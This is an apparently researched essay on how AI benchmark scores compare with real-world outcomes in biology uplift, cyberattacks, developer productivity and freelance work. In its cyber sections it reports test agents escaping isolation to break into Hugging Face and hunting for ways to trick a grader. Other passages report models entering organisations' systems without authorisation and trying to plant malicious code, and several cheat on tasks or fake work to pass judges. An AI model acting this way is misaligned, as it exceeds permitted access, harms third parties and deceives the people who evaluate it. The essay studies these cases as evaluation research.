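In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for METR. The 94% is o3's percentile rank among the experts, not its score. Experts average about 22% on this test, so a model could outperform nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

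Models that anyone can download now outscore the experts too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes its first open model, compares 13 such models. On the 107 VCT questions that don't require images, the best model scored 56.4%, Reflection's Beam scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%. On a related test of practical work with human pathogens, all 13 scored above the experts' reference score of 31%. The post for METR points out that companies used to cite below-expert scores to help rule out risks, which they can no longer do. The high scores don't establish a risk either, because answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than carrying out an experiment.

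### Novices who answer with a model's help

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested the next step, whether an untrained person can get the right answers out of a model. Novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

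On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On the test about human pathogens, the same groups scored 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results therefore show that novices with models can match experts without them, but they don't measure how much experts would gain from using models.

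The paper's abstract says models made novices "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Only ten people answered the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, so they may have been better than average at getting help from them.

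Novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A score for the model alone would overestimate what these novices achieved with it, even on tasks outside the laboratory.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the novices could search the web with a research tool, and a few found the exam's questions posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

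### From answers to laboratory work

A few small studies had already taken place in laboratories. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five who had ChatGPT finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished either way, chance alone would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time.

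During the pilot's development, a version of the model that could see and hear kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. On a question set, this would count as one wrong answer, but in a laboratory it can waste hours.

The largest trial so far comes from Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 156 hours in total. They got safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but no one showed them how to do the tasks.

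The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence of steps needed to make a virus: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

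Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the single tasks, from which the number of people follows:

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
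| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five tasks. Neither result is strong evidence by itself. If models made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would be ahead on at least four of five about 38% of the time. The main outcome depends on how many of the people who produced virus also managed the cloning, which was four of 14 in the group with models and five of nine in the other. If two more of the 14 had managed it, the group with models would have been ahead.

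The clearest gain was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also succeeded more often, though the difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025).

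People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent and the result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### What the intervals exclude

For the main outcome, the ratio of 0.79 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

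To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI models raise success on a "typical" task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the same as the earlier interval's by coincidence. If 10% of novices complete a task without AI, a factor of 1.42 means that 14% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 7% to 26%.

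The pooled interval is consistent with AI models making no difference, or even doing some harm. The estimated probability of a benefit is 85.5%, well short of the usual standard of proof. The interval does make a gain of more than 2.6 times unlikely for tasks, people and AI models like those in the trial.

The gains were larger on the written tests. Novices with models scored 5.4 times as high on the VCT as those without, and 4.0 times as high on the pathogen test. Both ratios lie outside the pooled interval, although the two studies used many of the same models. Comparing ratios avoids subtracting a laboratory result from a test score, but the comparison is imperfect because the participants differed and the success rate without models limits how large a ratio can be. The ratio for cell culture could not have exceeded 1.8, because 55% of people succeeded without models, but the ratio for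 virus production could have, because only 12% did.

The gain on a whole project could also fall outside the interval for a typical task, because gains on successive tasks multiply. If success on each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, success on all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The pooled estimate for the actual core tasks was lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

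### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

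| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

The median forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with models (27%) to finish, and four did. That forecast was about five times too high. Chance can't explain the difference, since four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%.

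Part of the forecasters' error was underestimating how hard the tasks were for any novice, with or without AI. They expected nearly twice as many people to succeed without models as actually did. The trial is much less clear about the gain from models, because the expected ratio of 2.3 is inside the interval for the main outcome and a larger trial might still have found it.

The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but the ratio between their two forecasts is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They may have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI, though this is a guess because there were only 17 virologists.

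These figures are the best available measure of how far informed people overestimated the help models would give novices. Benchmark scores probably contributed to the error, but the survey didn't test that, and some forecasters may have relied more on their own experience with AI or laboratory work.

After learning the results, the forecasters changed their risk estimates only slightly. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

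### Whether the trial understates the help

A determined user might get more out of the same models than these participants did. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture to the model, though doing so could have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The trial measured the models' ability combined with the participants' skill in using them, so its results are a doubtful guide to the worst case, and Hong and colleagues say that it may not be appropriate to use them to estimate it.

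Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence against the idea that people used the models too little. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had the equipment and materials ready and didn't have to combine their results into a single working process. These simplifications probably raised success rates in both groups. It is harder to say whether they also changed the ratio between the groups, since a model might be more or less useful for the parts the trial left out. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in the post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

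Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). This may have contributed to the disappointing results, along with a lack of hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. If so, better models could help novices more even if their hands-on skill stayed the same.

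### Whether experts would gain more

People with training know what to ask and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. They may also need help with only one or two steps, whereas a novice needs help with nearly all of them. A trial with novices could therefore miss a gain that matters, especially if attackers have some training. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a small gain for novices could matter if enough of them benefited.

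There is little evidence about how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory. That suggests the gap between written tasks and laboratory work isn't limited to novices, but a general finding about researchers can't replace a trial of particular tasks.

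Such a trial would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much in experience that chance could easily put the better ones in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing the results. If the tasks involved new research, they would also have to decide what counts as success, because there would be no established procedure to compare the work with.

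### Newer models and newer trials

AI companies released new models during the trial, and participants got GPT-5 only in its last weeks. Later models are probably more helpful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also describes where the models still fall short. Both studies measure what models write, however, and the 2025 trial showed how little of that may carry over to laboratory work.

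The newer trials with people are small, and most test written work rather than laboratory work. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert scored the plans, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

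Beam had scored twice the expert reference on the pathogen test, yet the typical novice who used it for five hours earned no points in the trial. This is another sign that a knowledge score can greatly overstate practical help. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* goes too far when it concludes that neither model offers novices material help. Everyone in the trial had a model, so there was no control group. And if the concern is a rare success, one high scorer in ten matters more than the median.

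According to Zhang and colleagues, however, Anthropic found notable gains for novices in small trials of planning, and these results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. The post for METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The post argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and recommends running such trials every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use in between.

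After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. They predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too low by as much as the first ones were too high.

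## What models did outside the tests

Evaluators can check a capability score against what the model later does in the real world. Since 2025, a few incidents and studies have allowed rough comparisons of this kind. Some suggest that tests understated what models could do, and others that tests overstated it.

### Comparing a score with later events

Before seeing any results, the evaluator uses the test to write down a prediction about the real activity, for example that a model will break into 15 of 100 companies of a certain kind. Someone then observes the same model attempting that activity and counts every attempt. The prediction was too low for that target if the model breaks into 30 of the companies, and too high if it breaks into 5.

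Almost no published evidence meets these conditions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as deception and self-replication. They found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect a result to hold outside the experiment. They add that this may lead people to underestimate the real risk. A test that doesn't resemble real use could also lead people to overestimate it.

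Most of the evidence comes from incident reports or trials with human participants, and both are biased. People usually hear about an attack because it worked or nearly worked, and nobody counts the failures. A model that makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so one successful attack is very weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

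Trials count failures too, but they measure average use. Suppose one user in 100 can get a model to do something dangerous. A trial of 50 people then has about a 60% chance of including no such user. Earlier test results for the same model therefore tend to look too low when compared with incidents and too high when compared with trials.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran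 their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reached other systems from there.

Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main model was one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI reports a 30.3% success rate for Sol on ExploitGym, but that figure is for agents working separately. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task to gather information for the others, which a lone agent can't do. A single-agent score therefore probably understated the best that many agents could achieve together.

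Nobody can say by how much, because OpenAI's 30.3% is for Sol and METR couldn't run the internal model. METR also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The same agents that got into a real company's servers spent days looking for a general way to trick the ExploitGym grader, and they didn't find one in the period METR studied. They had already worked out how to produce flags that the grader would have accepted, but they held back because they wrongly expected a further check on how they had obtained them.

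The intrusion doesn't provide a success rate against real companies either. METR's agreed scope excluded whether the agents had attacked other targets, so there may have been other attacks, failed or successful, that its report doesn't cover.

### Three organisations and 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to PBS News, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Like the Hugging Face intrusion, these incidents happened during testing, not while customers were using the models.

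PBS News also reports that basic techniques were enough, which suggests that the organisations' defences were weak in places. That fits AISI's April conclusion, based on its cyber ranges, that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. The report can't confirm the range scores, though, because the models were different and the ranges start with the attacker already inside the network.

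According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs. That is about one in 23,500, but it isn't the success rate of an attack, because in most runs the model presumably never tried to enter a real system. The success rate would be 50% if models tried in 12 runs, for example, but 0.1% if they tried in 6,000.

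### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges, also in July 2026, gives a better count. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI listed 19 such actions.

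| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. The next most serious attempts also failed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

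AISI's record includes these failures because it reviewed every run. If it had learned only of successful attempts, it might have had almost nothing to report. The failures also support the earlier concern about ranges without defenders, since alert people stopped the agents.

The 21% for Mythos 5 is a rough estimate of how often the model tends to go beyond its task. The usual 95% interval for nine runs in 43 is about 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also misled the agent into concluding that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

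The failures are also weak evidence about capability. AISI had set the agents a different task, and a person who wanted to attack that software project could have directed the model better.

### An espionage campaign with about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which people directed Claude. Anthropic says a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. This gives at least a rough count of successes and targets, though the attackers chose the targets and helped with the attacks.

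PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outside experts were sceptical of the claimed level of automation. Even if the AI did 80–90% of the work, that figure doesn't measure how often the work succeeded.

Anthropic's full report also says that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work. Hacking tests mostly don't measure how much such errors would hinder an attacker. The grader rejects an invented flag immediately, while a real attacker has to spend time checking the claim. Under a rule that counts any success in 12 attempts, the invented flag also carries no penalty.

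Anthropic compares the campaign with its evaluations, which had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and says it was struck by how quickly real-world use had developed at scale. But the only prediction it reports having made is that these capabilities would continue to evolve, which is too vague to show whether the evaluation results were too high or too low.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

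The best-known evidence that AI looked stronger in tests than in use is a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

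| | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers expected AI to shorten a one-hour task to about 46 minutes, but with AI it took about 71. They didn't notice the slowdown, so a survey of them would have wrongly shown a speedup.

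The trial compared AI's effect with forecasts that didn't come from test scores. Impressive benchmark results probably made the forecasters more optimistic, but the trial can't show how much. It also measured average use in a demanding setting. The projects were large and had strict standards for new code, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that better prompting or a better harness might have produced a speedup with the same models.

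In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up study of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30–50% of those who took part said they withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

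This effect can be large. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 21.5%. The study will measure a saving of about 15% if the developer holds back half of the 30, and 5% if the developer holds back all of them. Because of this effect, METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the true speedup.

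The study still provides little evidence of how large the speedup is. METR's progress report for February 2026 says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. METR is more cautious in the study itself. Both intervals include zero, and METR bases its view that developers have become faster largely on conversations with them.

### More code than finished software

Time saved on tasks doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. For people who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they estimate these increases:

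| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

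Their explanation is that people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, then

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-assisted work and H the human work, both starting at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if X grows without limit, output rises by only 26%.

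A benchmark score can therefore accurately measure how often a model writes working code and still be a very poor guide to how much software people will release, even if the model hasn't failed at anything. These estimates are less certain than those from a randomised trial because the developers chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues also had no direct measure of software quality and didn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

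### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to a fifth

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is itself a test, but its tasks are close to paid work. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

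Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of the Index's projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. METR's time horizon for the same model was roughly 12 hours, which might have led someone to expect it to complete about half of the projects. METR made no such prediction. Its tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so applying the horizon to architecture or animation would be an error. Models also did no worse on the Index's long projects than on its short ones, so a time horizon doesn't fit the results.

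Scores then rose quickly. The same post gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and IT Brew later reported about 20% for the top models. But the evaluators had also changed the setup, giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a larger budget and a second agent that criticised its work. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results, but gives no score for an older model in the new setup. Some of the increase may therefore reflect ability that the first tests failed to elicit.

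The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with a model. It adjusted the model judge so that its pass rate on older agents matched the human one, about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for the human judges. Its false-pass rate must have been at least 11% for both new models, but no more than about 3% for the older ones. As with the judges of software repairs, false passes became more common as the agents improved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D design, which a judge could discover only by opening the design itself.

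Even an accurate score on the Index wouldn't measure how many jobs AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Index's projects are well defined and self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people, which probably makes the score too high as an estimate for all remote work. They also left out back-end programming, which may make the score too low, since models are relatively good at software.

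### Changed models, added safeguards and learning users

A real-world result can differ from an accurate test score because the model changed in between. Models can also change during a study, as when the laboratory trial in biology added GPT-5 in its last weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such updates among the threats to a study's conclusions, along with control groups that secretly use AI, and recommends keeping the model version fixed.

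Between METR's two developer trials, the estimated effect of AI on task time went from a 19% increase to an 18% decrease for the returning developers. This 37-point change can't be credited to improvements in the models alone, because the developers had also gained experience and moved to more autonomous tools. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

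Safeguards can hide an ability that a test measured correctly. AISI tested Mythos 5 and Sol with their cyber classifiers off, in configurations that the public can't buy. If customers never manage an attack with the protected versions, the reason may be that the classifiers work, and the test score could still be accurate for the model without them.

Users also get better at working with a model over time. Suppose a test puts a model's success rate at 40%, but users succeed 30% of the time in the first month and 50% a year later with the same model. The score was too high for the first month and too low a year later, so a prediction about real use needs to specify when it applies as well as what it predicts.

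METR is considering several changes to its developer trials. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would make it harder for them to hold back particular tasks. But it would discourage even more of the developers who depend on AI, and would make a real effect harder to detect. With a fixed set of tasks, developers couldn't choose which ones to submit, but the study would no longer measure the work they would have done anyway.

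## When the direction of the net error can be known

Studies of AI capability scores have found errors from a fraction of a percentage point to 66 points, some upward and some downward. The table compares the clearest cases.

| Source of error | Direction | Measured size | Target quantity | Figure for an opposing error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline tasks: grader passes an idle agent | Up | 0 to 35 points for GPT-4o | Success on similar tasks | No |
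| SWE-bench Verified: tests accept wrong patches | Up | 14.6 points | Success on similar tasks | Yes, up to 9 points from rejected good patches |
| SWE-bench Verified: solutions in training data | Up | 6 to 14 points | Success on unfamiliar software | No |
| SWE-bench Verified: maintainers reject passing patches | Up | 24 points | Patches that projects would merge | Yes, but from only 27 issues |
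| Cybench: models look up solutions | Up | 0 to 15 points | Honest success on similar tasks | No |
| METR's tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol cheats | Depends on the scoring rule | 11 to over 270 hours | Honest time horizon | No |
| ARC-AGI-3: harness deletes reasoning and old messages | Down | 37 points for GPT-6 Astra | Best achievable performance on the games | Yes, about 2 points from picking the best run |
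| CyberSecEval 2: weak harness | Down | 66 points | Best achievable performance | No |
| The Last Ones: no defenders | Up | No figure | Attacks on defended companies | No |
| Biology: written tests instead of laboratory work | Up | Models multiply novices' test scores by 5.4, but laboratory success by about 1.4 | Help to novices in a laboratory | No |
| Remote Labor Index: model judge replaces people | Up | 12 points for GPT-5.5 | Verdicts of human judges | Yes, the 12 points are a net error |

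The direction of the error depends heavily on what the score is meant to measure. Scores were too low in both cases where the target was best achievable performance, and too high where it was real-world effects or human judgements of finished work. Astra's missing 37 points aren't an error when ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models in the same harness.

A model's score also depends on the theory used to compute it. Item response theory allows some questions to be more informative about ability than others, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state and defend such choices.

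These cases can't show how large a typical error is, because researchers are more likely to audit a test that looks broken, and a finding that a test works well attracts less attention. Uuk and colleagues faced a similar problem in their review of evidence on loss of control. Their sample probably contained too many striking positive results, but they still found the evidence weak, so they could argue that this bias ran against their conclusion. That argument doesn't work for the table, because a preference for striking results would exaggerate errors in both directions.

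### Conditions for knowing the direction

Suppose the upward biases in a score add up to between U₁ and U₂ points, and the downward biases to between D₁ and D₂. The net error then lies between

U₁ − D₂ and U₂ − D₁

The score is definitely too high if the smallest plausible upward error (U₁) is greater than the largest plausible downward error (D₂), and definitely too low if the smallest plausible downward error (D₁) is greater than the largest plausible upward error (U₂).

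The direction of the net error is easiest to know when every material error runs the same way. For example, an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. It has no genuine successes for the grader to reject, so the entire score is upward error. If an agent solved every task, any grading error would lower its score.

In CyberSecEval 2, the error on one side was large enough to reveal the direction of the net error. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 5% on exploiting buffer overflows, so that score could be at most 5 points too high. A better harness raised it to 71%. Even if nine in ten of the later successes had been false, the remaining 7% would still exceed the original score. So even without an audit, it is clear that 5% was too low as an estimate of best achievable performance.

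SWE-bench Verified does not meet this condition. If between half and all of the disputed patches were misgraded, accepting wrong patches raised scores by 7 to 15 points and rejecting correct ones lowered them by 4.5 to 9. These ranges overlap, so the net error could be in either direction.

An evaluator can also measure the target directly instead of estimating each error separately. METR did this when it asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that the benchmark had already graded. The 24-point gap includes every error that made the two verdicts differ, even errors nobody has identified.

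### Errors measured one at a time

Errors measured in separate studies can't simply be added together. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a study has several biases. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, simulated studies of whether breastfeeding affects childhood asthma, with faults including wrong reports from parents, families who dropped out and an unmeasured risk factor. Correcting one fault at a time left a bias of more than 20%, while correcting all of them together brought it below 10%. The two approaches gave similar results in the real study on which they based the simulation, so the problem isn't always serious.

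In an invented example, a model truly solves 30% of tasks in a simple harness and 60% in a strong one, and the grader accepts 20% of failed attempts in both. The score in the simple harness is 44%. One team audits the grader there and finds that false passes add 14 points. Another team reruns the test in the strong harness with the same grader, and the score rises by 24 points to 68%. Applying both corrections to the original score gives 54%, which is 6 points below the true 60%. The strong harness leaves fewer failures for the grader to accept, so its benefit is larger than the second team measured. Auditing the grader on the strong harness runs would have given the correct 60%.

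### Why unmeasured errors can't be assumed to cancel

False passes and the elicitation gap roughly cancel only if they are about the same size, and there is no general reason why they should be. An evaluator who has measured neither therefore can't assume that they cancel. *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*, a paper on combining studies that lack some data, describes two biases that can oppose each other. It notes that researchers often can't verify the size or direction of these biases because both depend on unknown quantities. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, which gives advice on reviewing environmental research, recommends estimating the direction and size of each bias where possible, but not making an uninformed guess.

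The strongest result on this problem concerns language models as judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if researchers know nothing about a judge's errors, they can't infer anything about the true share of yeses from its yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that passes 60% of attempts might be accurate, but it might also pass 60% of the good attempts and 60% of the bad ones. In that case, the true solve rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

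Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Assuming that good attempts pass at least as often as bad ones doesn't help either, because the two rates could still be equal.

Outside evidence about the judge's accuracy does help. Suppose it accepts at least a share c of good attempts and rejects at least a share d of bad ones. If the pass rate is p, the true solve rate s must satisfy

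(p + d − 1)/d ≤ s ≤ p/c

With a pass rate of 60%, c of 80% and d of 90%, the true rate lies between about 56% and 75%. Chen and colleagues also show that evaluators lose information if they only count the votes of several judges. In a test on toxic text with three models, they roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's own error limits and tracking which models agreed.

The pass rate always lies within the range that this formula gives. Knowing that a judge is at least 80% or 90% accurate is therefore not enough to tell whether its score is too high or too low, unless the judge never makes one kind of mistake. If it never passes a bad attempt, d is 1 and the lower limit equals the pass rate, as assumed in the lower-bound argument. For any other judge, an evaluator also needs evidence that one kind of mistake occurs at or above some minimum rate.

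Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a common failure is "incredible certitude", which means reporting an exact figure that rests on assumptions nobody can support. One form is "dueling certitudes", where different assumptions produce contradictory predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could easily have become an example, with one analyst quoting 11 hours and another 270. METR (2026) avoided this by reporting a range, with the result under each scoring rule.

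### Combining tests and comparing groups

When evaluators can't measure a test's bias, they can sometimes add a second test with a different bias. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend combining methods whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when those biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. For example, a hacking test with a strict grader and a small budget probably underestimates a model's ability, while one with generous hints probably overestimates it. If both suggest that the model can attack a certain kind of system, neither bias is likely to explain the agreement. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if both tests used old public challenges, because memorised solutions could inflate both scores.

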